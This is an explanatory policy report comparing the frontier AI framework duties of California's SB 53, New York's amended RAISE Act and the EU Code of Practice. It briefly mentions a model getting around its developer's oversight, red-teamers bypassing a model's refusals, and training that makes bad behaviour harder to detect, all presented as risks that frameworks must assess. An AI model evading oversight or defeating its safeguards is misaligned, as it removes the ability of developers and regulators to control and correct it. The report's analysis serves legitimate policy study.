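# What a Frontier Safety Framework Must Contain under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code of Practice

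## The three texts and the developers they cover

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a company that builds frontier AI models, the most capable models at a given time, explains how it looks for severe risks in those models and what it will do when it finds one. These risks could kill many people or do enormous damage at once. For example, a model might help someone make a biological weapon, or it might carry out a cyberattack with nobody directing it. Most frameworks list the capabilities that would worry the company, the tests for them, and the safeguards that a model with those capabilities must have before release.

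Companies wrote the first frameworks voluntarily. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The same month, at an international AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks, to define the point at which a risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. No regulator could enforce these promises, and California's legislators later gave this as a reason for acting. In SB 53's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they credited the major developers with making frameworks an industry best practice, but added that "not all developers are providing reporting that is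 consistent and sufficient". New York's legislators used nearly the same words in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both call the document a frontier AI framework and define it as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". They define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident of a listed kind. The European counterpart is the Safety and Security Framework, described in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models (the Code). It addresses systemic risk, a broader notion that covers large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

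### Legal status and dates

SB 53 has the simplest history. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it has bound developers since 1 January 2026.

New York's legislature passed a first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, but only after legislators had agreed to change it. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill put broad duties on developers "without adequate specificity". According to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a legislator introduced the replacement on 6 January 2026, the second chamber passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The replacement, S. 8828, repeals the December article in full, though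 lawyers call it an amendment. The new article's definitions and list of framework contents follow SB 53 almost word for word, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Summaries of the RAISE Act written before the spring of 2026 are therefore likely to describe duties that no longer exist.

New York is already preparing for that date. The Act assigns its administration to an office within the state's Department of Financial Services (the DFS office), now named the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the state opened a registration portal for large developers on 10 November 2026. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposed "RAISE Act 2.0" that would add independent audits by state-licensed auditors and possibly limits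 on computing power. Both state statutes face pressure from the Trump administration, which wants a single federal law in their place.

The EU's AI Act sets binding duties, and the Code of Practice, which providers may choose to sign, explains how to meet them. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, but it gives little idea of what would be enough. Independent experts drafted the more detailed Code, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have judged the Code adequate for showing compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

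The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025 for models released on or after that date. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) states that providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to make them comply. The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates its first formal requests for information to 29 August. Some of those requests concerned model safety, security and external evaluation, which the Code's Safety and Security chapter covers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission had also put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents.

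### Who has signed the Code

As of September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, IBM, Cohere and Aleph Alpha. Euronews (2025) counted about 26 when the Commission first announced the list. At least one company in an older Commission list, Accexible, is no longer listed.

Fewer companies have taken on the Safety and Security chapter in practice than have signed the Code. The Code's other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to every provider of a general-purpose model, but the Commission describes the safety chapter as relevant only to the small number of providers with the most advanced models. A signatory whose models all fall below the systemic-risk threshold does not have to write a Safety and Security Framework.

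Two large American developers did not sign the full EU Code. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the rules would hold back innovation and that Europe was taking the wrong course, Euronews reported. (Meta did sign a separate Commission code on AI-generated content, according to the Commission's list.) xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, having criticized the rest as "overreach", according to TechInformed. For safety framework purposes, xAI is therefore in the same position as OpenAI or Google. No Chinese company was on the first list of signatories, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba is on the current one.

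A provider that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission that it does so by what the AI Act calls alternative adequate means. A signatory can show that it followed the Code's measures, but Meta would have to explain what it does instead and why that is good enough, with no guarantee that the Commission will agree. The Commission presents less paperwork and more legal certainty as the main advantage of signing. However, a non-signatory could in principle satisfy Article 55 with a document that looks quite unlike a Safety and Security Framework.

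### Which developers each text covers

Under all three texts, whether a developer is covered depends mainly on how many arithmetic operations it used to train a model. This number, usually called training compute, is a rough stand-in for the model's capability.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act use the same tests to determine which developers they cover. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and a frontier developer is anyone who has trained one or begun to. A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Only large frontier developers must write and publish a framework. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

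The revenue test counts sales, not investment. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars and trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, but sold very little, would not need a framework in either state. It would need one from the January after its revenue exceeded the threshold.

The RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York State, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* points out that a company headquartered outside the state can still be covered. A developer that sells a chatbot to the general public would very likely fall under the law.

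The AI Act's compute threshold is ten times lower. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, regardless of the company's revenue. A provider can try to persuade the Commission that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users.

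A worked case makes the gap concrete. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. Suppose a company's largest model has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens, the figures that Meta published for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. The sum is

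6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

That is nearly four times the EU threshold and well under half of the American one. If the company offers the model in the EU, the AI Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the company must either follow the Code or show that it complies in another way. In California and New York, the company is not a frontier developer, whatever its revenue, and does not need a framework or a transparency report. Mistral AI would have been in roughly this position with Mistral Large 2, its leading model of July 2024. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 2 × 10^25 operations, but this is an informed guess because Mistral did not publish the inputs to the calculation.

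At least one existing model passes 10^26 operations, so summaries of the American laws that claim none does are wrong, or at least out of date. If they were right, the statutes would regulate nobody. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train. Outside estimates like this can be quite inaccurate, but this one would have to be five times too high for Grok 4 not to pass the threshold. Press reports on the New York portal, including The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, also name OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that must register, which would be true only if each had at least begun to train a model above the threshold. These reports reflect journalists' reading of the law, not a finding by the state. Better evidence should come in 2027, because the DFS office must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed with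 it.

The American compute test counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The total is easy to calculate when one company does all of this. But if a second company slightly adjusts a freely available model that already exceeds 10^26 operations, the wording could be read to make that company a frontier developer too. Neither statute's definitions settle the point, and National Law Review advises only that fine-tuning calls for closer assessment.

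The main argument for counting operations is that a company can calculate its total before training starts and an outsider can reasonably estimate it, whereas nobody knows what a model can do until it exists. The weakness is that dangerous capability may not always need so much compute. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. They also told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to recommend changes. It must consider how early a developer can tell that the law covers it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the answer. The department can only recommend changes, so moving the threshold would take a new statute. In the EU, the Commission can change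 the 10^25 figure itself.

### The framework and the report on each model

All three regimes require a second kind of document besides the framework, a report on a single model that records what happened when the company applied its framework to that model. The framework itself covers all of the company's frontier models, including ones it has not built yet, and stays in force until the company revises it. For example, a framework might state that a model able to give expert-level help with biological weapons must have certain safeguards before release. The report on a new model would then state whether the model has that ability and which safeguards it received.

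In California and New York, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it makes a new or substantially modified frontier model available to others. The report must give the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them, and a way for people to contact the developer. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part and the other steps it took to follow its framework. Both statutes let developers include this information in a longer document, such as the system cards (technical reports on a new model's abilities and safety tests) that many already publish at launch.

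The Code's equivalent is the Model Report, which a signatory sends to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, before release and updates as the risks change. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, it should document in detail how the company identified and analysed the risks, what it did about them, how the model behaves and what external evaluators found. The company also sends the AI Office its Safety and Security Framework, unredacted, within five business days of confirming it. The public may see only a summary of either document.

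| Document | Regime | What it covers | When it is due | Main reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | California, New York | All of a large frontier developer's frontier models | In force at all times, with a review at least once a year | The public |
| Transparency report | California, New York | One model | At or before deployment | The public |
| Safety and Security Framework | EU Code | All of a signatory's models with systemic risk | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the test, and at least two weeks before release | The AI Office |
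| Model Report | EU Code | One model | Before release | The AI Office |

A system card can satisfy the American duty to report on a model, but it cannot replace the framework. A large frontier developer that published thorough test results with every release but had no framework would still violate SB 53.

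## California and New York: a published account of the developer's own approach

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*(a), as reproduced by Public.Law, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework for its frontier models. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten matters.

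Each of the four verbs adds a duty. The developer must write the framework, so an unwritten practice that a few senior staff understand is not enough. To implement it, the developer has to set up whatever the document describes, such as a testing team or a review committee. Complying means following the document when a particular model is ready, even if a rule has become inconvenient. Publishing means putting the framework on the company's website where people can easily find it. The statute does not define "implement" or "comply with", and they overlap, but a company could do one without the other, for example by creating the review committee its framework describes and then releasing a model before the committee has met.

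For companies that already had voluntary frameworks, the requirement to "comply with" them probably made the biggest difference. California doesn't set how long outside testers must have with a new model, but it enforces whatever the company's framework promises. If a framework promises testers three weeks with every new model before release and the company gives them only one, the company has broken California law, and the state's Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty. If the framework had promised only "appropriate" access, one week might well have been lawful.

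### The ten matters

In plain words, the framework must describe how the developer approaches:

1. building national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices into the framework;
2. setting thresholds, the levels of capability at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them (the developer may use several tiers);
3. applying mitigations, meaning safeguards that reduce a risk, on the basis of those assessments;
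4. reviewing the assessments, and whether the mitigations are adequate, when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. using outside parties to assess the risks and test how well the mitigations work;
6. revisiting and updating the framework, including what triggers an update and how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report;
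7. protecting the weights of unreleased models (the learned numbers that make a model work) from tampering or theft, whether by insiders or outsiders;
8. identifying critical safety incidents and responding to them;
9. governing itself internally so that staff carry out all of these processes;
10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

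This is a list of topics, and the developer supplies the substance of every one. The thresholds in the second item, for example, are the ones "used by the large frontier developer", so the company decides where they lie. The word "adequacy" appears once, in the fourth item, but the developer is the one that reviews whether its mitigations are adequate. Justine Gluck, in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, points out that neither state's law explicitly requires any specific test, which leaves it unclear how much testing a developer must do to comply. (Gluck is a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.)

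### Why California chose disclosure

In 2024, a year before SB 53, California's legislators passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, also written by Senator Scott Wiener. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a developer would have needed safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and the ability to shut the model down completely before training a covered model. It would also have had to hire independent auditors every year, and the largest penalties would have been a percentage of the cost of the computing power.

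Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In his veto message he called for rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", in other words, evidence about what models can do and how fast that is changing. He also complained that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. (SB 53 is also aimed at the largest models, so this second objection evidently did not decide the matter.)

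Newsom then set up a working group, whose leaders included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. The group's California Report on Frontier AI Policy became the main intellectual support for SB 53. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the group emphasized whistleblower protections and alignment with leading safety practices. Legislators endorsed the group's principles in SB 53's opening findings, reproduced by AGORA, and wrote that a transparent "evidence environment" would let policymakers protect consumers, "leverage industry expertise, and recognize leading safety practices".

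Legislators probably chose to have developers explain their own methods because methods for testing frontier models are new and change quickly, and many of the people who understand them best work for the companies that the law regulates. If legislators had written particular tests into a statute in 2025, developers might have had to keep running them long after better ones appeared. Requiring each company to explain its own methods avoids this problem. It also lets the state, outside researchers and rival companies compare those methods, so that legislators could later base stricter rules on what had worked.

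The law was also meant to fix uneven reporting under the voluntary system. A careful company that publishes its safety practices takes on work and invites criticism that a less careful rival can avoid, without penalty, by publishing little. Requiring every large frontier developer to publish removes some of that advantage, and it adds relatively little work for the careful companies because they already had frameworks. Legislators expected greater transparency to improve accountability, competition and public trust, and wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

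Wiener and Newsom both presented the law as a balance. When Newsom signed it, Wiener said the state had a responsibility to support innovation while setting commonsense guardrails to understand and reduce risk. Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states while the country had no comprehensive federal law.

The case for disclosure seems stronger as a reason not to prescribe particular tests than as a reason to set no standard of care. A law can require a company to act reasonably without specifying how, and courts have long applied that standard to new technologies. Legislators wrote in the last of their findings that collective safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", in proportion to the risks, but they did not make due care one of the statute's duties.

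### New York's wording

New York's list is the same. Section 1421 of the amended Act, printed in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses the same four verbs and then sets out the same ten matters in the same order. Apart from letters in place of numbers, a missing hyphen and an adjusted cross-reference, the items are identical. The difference that might matter comes just before the list:

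| | California, section 22757.12(a) | New York, section 1421(1) |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer must do with the framework | Write, implement, comply with and publish it | The same |
| How the framework must treat the ten matters | It "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" them | It "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles" them |
| The ten matters | Items 1 to 10 | The same, lettered (a) to (j) |

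Gluck compared the two verbs and concluded that the difference may have no practical effect, because the same detailed requirements follow each. At most, she thought, "handles" might modestly signal that New York expects a company to describe what it actually does instead of giving a high-level description of its process. Her reading of the verbs seems right, because an approach can be a general attitude or a plan, but it is hard to describe how a company handles something without describing some practice.

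The words "in detail" probably matter more. A framework might cover the seventh item, the security of model weights, in one sentence: "We take a risk-based approach to protecting our model weights, in line with industry practice." In California, the company could argue that this describes its approach. New York requires the company to describe in detail how it handles weight security, and the sentence seems unlikely to meet that standard. To comply there, the company would need to explain such things as who can access the weights, what stops an employee from copying them and how the company would notice an attempt.

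New York's Attorney General can seek a penalty when a large frontier developer fails to publish a "compliant" document, so the state could argue that a framework without enough detail is not compliant. It could add that legislators copied almost everything else from California but changed these words, and that courts usually try to give effect to every word in a statute.

A developer could respond that the Act does not say how much detail is enough, and that its drafters may only have been tidying the wording. The Act also lets companies redact trade secrets and security-sensitive information, and a good description of weight security would contain much of both. The states' requirements may also differ less than the two sentences suggest, because both states define a framework as documented protocols. A single sentence about a risk-based approach is hardly a protocol, so California's Attorney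 General might also have a case against a developer that published nothing more. No New York court has interpreted the phrase, because the Act is not yet in force.

Both laws require a developer to comply with whatever its framework contains, so every specific promise is one it might break. This gives a company's lawyers good reason to prefer "appropriate testing" to "at least 200 hours of testing by specialists". The words "in detail" in New York's opening sentence give the state a textual basis for objecting to such vague wording, while California's opening sentence has little to discourage it. Most large developers will probably write one framework for both states, so New York's wording may also shape what Californians read.

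However, the phrase governs how fully a company must describe its practices, not how good they must be. A developer could describe in detail a testing programme that consists of one weak test.

### The version New York repealed

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), an alert from the law firm Cooley, describes the differences. A large developer would have had to publish a "safety and security protocol" that specified its protections against critical harm, described its cybersecurity measures, detailed its testing procedures and named the senior staff responsible for compliance. Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, from listed kinds of model behaviour. The Act would also have required a yearly independent audit.

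Its most important provision barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk ...". Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act has a similar provision.

Suppose a company finds in testing that a new model gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Its framework allows the release of such a model once the company adds a filter to block dangerous questions. The company adds the filter, and its own staff find that it fails fairly often, but the framework sets no minimum success rate, so the company puts the model on sale. Under the repealed ban, the state could have argued in court that the remaining risk was unreasonable and the release therefore illegal. Under the amended text, the company has followed its framework, so the state would have to find some other breach, such as a misleading statement about how well the filter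 works.

Governor Hochul had objected that the bill lacked specificity, and the ban on unreasonable risk was probably one of the provisions she had in mind. Before releasing a model, a developer would have had to predict what level of risk a court would later call reasonable, with no settled practice or earlier case to guide it. The penalties for a wrong prediction would have been ten times what they are now.

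This explains the objections to the ban better than it explains why New York's legislators removed it. They could have defined the vague standard themselves or told an agency to define it. Instead, they replaced the ban with California's list, which is more specific about what a company must write down but sets no level of safety. Uniformity also seems to have attracted them. Without a federal law, nearly identical laws in two large states come closer to a national rule than competing laws would, and a company can prepare for both at once. Cooley's lawyers advised that a single compliance programme is feasible if developers allow for the remaining differences.

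### New York's power to add requirements

One of those remaining differences could grow. Section 1429 authorizes the DFS office to adopt rules "as needed" to implement the Act. The office may also consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" if it determines that they would facilitate safety and transparency in keeping with the Act's purpose. One of the section's examples is "the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office".

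Developers do not currently have to send their frameworks to New York, because publishing them on their websites is enough under the Act. Requiring them to send a copy would achieve little unless the office required the unredacted text, which the EU's AI Office receives under the Code. The section does not specify which version the office could ask for, so any dispute would probably centre on the redaction provisions.

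The office could also use its power to explain what "in detail" means, for example by publishing a template with questions under each of the ten headings. A power to implement the Act would easily cover this. A rule setting a minimum quality for safeguards would be harder to defend, because the additional requirements that section 1429 mentions all concern information and legislators had just repealed the Act's main substantive standard.

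California's agencies have no comparable power. Early drafts of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General change the law's key definitions by regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, but legislators removed that power from the final text. The Office of Emergency Services can adopt regulations only on whether a federal incident-reporting rule can stand in for California's own. New York could therefore come to require more from frameworks than California does without either legislature voting again.

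New York had taken several administrative steps by late November 2026:

- On 21 September, Hochul announced the DFS office's first full-time employee. Marc Gilman became deputy director for the RAISE Act, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the governor's remark that the state might also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", an idea that California had abandoned with SB 1047.
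- Alongside the registration portal, which large developers must use by 1 January 2027, Hochul opened a research centre at Binghamton University that will help the office review companies' frameworks, Infobae reported.
- On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit dedicated to AI enforcement, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

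Registration is separate from the framework. Under section 1428, a large frontier developer files a disclosure statement listing its business names, addresses, main owners and three contact people, and renews it at least every two years. It also pays a share of the office's running costs.

None of these steps is a rule under section 1429. National Law Review's compliance guide, written after James's announcement, covers the portal and the department's filing guidance but mentions no regulation on what a framework must contain. The office has, however, used the guidance to fill in details without a formal rule. The Act requires summaries of internal-use risk assessments every three months unless the office agrees to another schedule, and the guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter.

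The planned review at Binghamton may matter more than any of this. If the centre reads the frameworks closely and the office tells companies where their frameworks fall short, developers could face pressure to improve them before New York adopts any regulations. It is too early to know whether either will happen.

### Whether the approach has to be adequate

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours stronger AI regulation, calls SB 53 a good first step but thinks it would be "woefully inadequate" as a federal standard. One of its main complaints is that the law does not require a company's commitments to be sufficient. In the group's view, nothing in SB 53 stops a company from publishing a framework that amounts to "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". A company that finds a catastrophic risk in a model already on the market has no statutory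 duty to reduce it. A company can also drop a commitment by publishing a new framework without it.

The example of a company that does nothing probably goes too far. A framework must by definition contain protocols, and a page saying that the company does nothing would contain none. The third item on the list also presupposes that the company applies some mitigations. California's Attorney General could reasonably argue that such a company had not published a framework.

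A milder, more realistic version of the objection still holds. A company could publish a framework with one test per risk, a threshold so high that no model is likely to reach it soon, and a single safeguard for models that do. That framework would be a documented protocol addressing all ten matters. If the company followed it and described it honestly, the state would have no obvious grounds for complaint under SB 53. New York could require a fuller description, but the protocol itself would be just as thin.

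Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed following New York's example. The group praised the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 because it required reasonable protections and prohibited releases that posed unreasonable risks. New York has since repealed that text, so the group's criticism of California now applies to New York too.

Supporters of disclosure can reply that a public commitment backed by law changes how companies behave, even if the state does not dictate its content. It does so partly through embarrassment, because every large frontier developer must answer the same ten questions in public, and a journalist, customer or worried employee can compare a weak answer with a rival's better one. Americans for Responsible Innovation concedes part of this argument, accepting that SB 53 holds developers legally accountable to their own commitments and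 lets independent experts criticize company practices.

A framework can also become evidence against the developer that published it. If a company breaks its own rules, the state does not have to prove what a reasonable developer would have done, because the company has already written down what it should have done. New York's Act does not let an injured person sue for violations of it, but section 1424 preserves rights and remedies under other laws. In a negligence case, a victim's lawyers could show the court a precaution that the developer had published and then ignored. They might also use other companies' frameworks to argue that the developer's own had always fallen below normal industry practice.

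This reply is convincing for a company that has promised a lot, but much less so for one that has promised little, since that company has fewer commitments to break and may not mind an unflattering comparison. The company could still face a negligence case, but only after the kind of harm the laws are meant to prevent.

The reply also depends on somebody finding out when a company breaks its commitments. Americans for Responsible Innovation expect enforcement to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions, because SB 53 has no systematic way of checking compliance. They quote the California Report: "Transparency alone is insufficient". In that passage, the working group argued from the history of the tobacco industry that companies can distort public understanding of a risk, so their claims need independent verification. SB 53's supporters also draw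 on this report. Legislators adopted its advice on disclosure, but on independent verification they only required each developer to describe how it uses outside parties.

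## The EU Code: a prescribed process for judging risk acceptable

A company that honestly described thin safeguards, and then followed them, would probably satisfy California's SB 53 but would not satisfy the EU Code. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, commits each signatory to adopting a "state-of-the-art" framework. The framework is meant to outline the processes and measures the company uses to ensure that the systemic risks from its models are acceptable. The European Commission, which publishes the official text, likewise describes the chapter as outlining "concrete state-of-the-art practices".

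The chapter's glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology. This goes beyond best practice, the methods that providers of such models already accept as the best available, so a company that copied its most careful rival could still fall short. Methods at the forefront in 2025 may be ordinary by 2027, and signatories must update their frameworks to keep up.

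The chapter contains ten Commitments, which are broad promises, each with one or more Measures that explain how to keep it. Measure 1.1 covers the framework's contents.

### What Measure 1.1 requires

In plain words, the framework must contain:

1. a high-level description of all the processes and measures, existing and planned, by which the company assesses and mitigates systemic risk under the chapter;
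2. the trigger points at which it will run extra, lighter evaluations of a model, with reasons for choosing them;
3. its acceptance criteria, the rules by which it decides that systemic risks are acceptable, including its systemic risk tiers (measurable levels of capability), again with reasons;
4. a high-level description of the safeguards it would need once a model reaches each tier;
5. forecasts of when it will have a model beyond the highest tier that its existing models have reached;
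6. whether governments or other outside actors influence its decisions to develop, release or use a model, and by what process;
7. how it divides responsibility for assessing and mitigating systemic risk among its staff and governing bodies;
8. how it will update the framework and determine that an update is confirmed.

The American lists require only descriptions, but Measure 1.1 also requires the company to justify its trigger points, acceptance criteria and forecasts. In California, a framework could state that the company tests its models every six months, while a signatory to the Code that chose the same interval as a trigger point would have to explain why six months is soon enough.

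Trigger points exist because a model's abilities can change between full assessments. The company can define them by time, training compute, stage of development or who has access to the model, among other things. For instance, it might run automated hacking tests each time it doubles the training compute and before it gives the model a new tool such as a web browser. These tests need not meet the chapter's usual standards of rigour, but if the scores rise sharply, the company may have to investigate further or begin a full assessment.

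The Code requires companies to forecast when their models will reach higher risk tiers, and neither American list has a similar requirement. For example, a company that has four tiers for cyberattacks and whose strongest model is at tier 2 must estimate when it will have a model beyond tier 2. It may give a range ("between March and October 2027") or probabilities ("30% by June 2027 and 70% by December"). It may use surveys or estimates produced with other companies, and it must state its assumptions and uncertainties.

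The chapter does not explain why it asks for forecasts, but they seem useful for preparing safeguards in time and for giving the AI Office some warning. Better protection for model weights, for example, can take many months to build, so a company that expects to need it by March has to start well before then. The forecasts could easily be wrong, and the chapter sets no standard of accuracy beyond what the company can "reasonably foresee". It also treats information about future developments as subject to change, so a company that reaches a tier earlier than it predicted has presumably not broken a promise.

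The item on outside actors is closer to the American approach, because a company must disclose whether governments influence its decisions but can answer that they don't.

### Weight security, incidents and other matters outside the list

Measure 1.1 does not mention the security of model weights or the response to safety incidents, which both American lists name. A signatory's framework has to cover them anyway, because its general description must include the company's measures for mitigating systemic risk under the whole chapter. The glossary counts the security measures in Commitment 6 and the incident reporting in Commitment 9 as mitigations. Other matters from the American lists enter the framework in the same way:

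| Matter named in the American lists | Where the Code imposes it |
|---|---|
| Security of unreleased model weights | Commitment 6 and Appendix 4 |
| Identifying and responding to safety incidents | Commitment 9 |
| Use of outside parties to assess risk | Measure 3.5 and Appendix 3.5 |
| Risk from the company's own use of its models | Measure 4.2, which covers decisions to use a model as well as to release it |

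The general description need only be "high-level", so a signatory's framework might contain less about weight security than a New York framework, which must describe it in detail. But the Code also requires particular results. Its security appendix, included in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial online edition by one of the drafters, calls for at least 256-bit encryption and a check at least every six months of who can access the weights. A company can replace the listed measures with others that achieve the same objectives. It explains the details to the AI Office in the Model Report.

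### The assessment cycle

Measure 1.2 requires a company to carry out a full risk assessment before it places a model on the EU market. The company must repeat the assessment if something seriously undermines its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable, and normally at least every six months for its most capable models. The assessment has four steps: identify the risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable and, if they are not, add safeguards and begin again.

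Suppose a company has just trained a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The company first identifies the systemic risks the model could pose. The Code requires every signatory to consider four specific risks, including cyber offence, and to look for others. The company then writes scenarios for each risk, such as one in which a small criminal gang uses the model to break into the control systems of a regional electricity network.

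To analyse this risk, the company gathers information that does not depend on the model, such as records of past attacks on power networks. It tests the model's abilities, using some open-ended tests that might reveal something unexpected. It works out the steps by which the attack could succeed, then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be as rough as "unlikely, but with high impact", or it can use percentages and sums in euros.

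The company next applies the acceptance criteria in its framework, with a safety margin for factors such as capabilities its testers failed to elicit. For example, if testers bypassed the model's refusals within a day and the criteria do not allow this for a model at that tier, the company cannot proceed with the release.

The company might respond by offering the hacking-related abilities only to customers whose identity it has checked. The Code then requires the company to return to the identification step, not just test this safeguard. A new safeguard can create new risks or hide old ones. For example, the gang might steal a checked customer's account. In a subtler example from the chapter, training a model on examples of bad behaviour makes such behaviour harder to detect later. The company can reuse any part of its first assessment that still holds, and it can release the model once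 it has determined that the risks are acceptable.

Under the American statutes, the company described earlier could release its model even though its filter against biological-weapons questions often failed. The Code's process would change that outcome. Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the company must justify how its criteria ensure that the risks are acceptable, which it could hardly do if the criteria ignored whether the filter worked.

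Each company still chooses how much risk to accept. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that setting the criteria in advance at least prevents companies from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. This is mostly right, but a company can update its framework at any time. It has to record how and why it changed the document and give the AI Office the new version, so it can still loosen its criteria, but it would be hard to do so without the AI Office knowing.

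### Deadlines for confirming the framework

Under the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the test for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The Code then requires the provider to confirm its framework both within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market.

For example, if a company notifies the Commission on 3 May 2027 and plans to release its model on 28 June, it must confirm its framework by 31 May, four weeks after the notification. If it plans to release the model on 7 June instead, it must confirm the framework by 24 May, two weeks before the release.

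A framework is confirmed once it has the approvals required by the company's own governance rules. The AI Office does not have to approve it. The company then has five business days to give the office access, so the office might first see the framework on 31 May for a release on 7 June. The Model Report is due by the release. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version explaining why it considers the risks acceptable.

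The Code therefore lets the company decide whether to release a model, instead of setting up a licensing system. The AI Office can examine the company's reasons, in most cases after the model is already on sale.

### The drafters' case for prescription

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) explains the Code's approach most fully. It calls for proportionate measures, meaning measures that are suitable and necessary for their purpose and do not impose an excessive burden. To be proportionate, measures should be stricter where risks are higher, or where severe harm is possible but uncertain. They should be specific, so that providers have "a clear understanding of how to meet" them. They should also differ, where it matters, with the type of risk, how a company distributes its model and where people use it.

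They also wanted measures that companies could not easily circumvent, so they tried to avoid unnecessary proxies. If a rule only required a model to score below 50% on one test of biological knowledge, a company could train the model to fail that test. A duty to investigate the risk with the best available methods is harder to evade, but also harder for a regulator to check.

Because AI changes quickly, the drafters tried to balance specific commitments with the flexibility to update them. They dropped the key performance indicators that earlier versions had attached to the measures, and proposed that companies consult sources that change with the field, such as incident databases and technical standards. They also said that the Code should recognize less burdensome methods that achieve equal or better safety, a principle the final chapter keeps.

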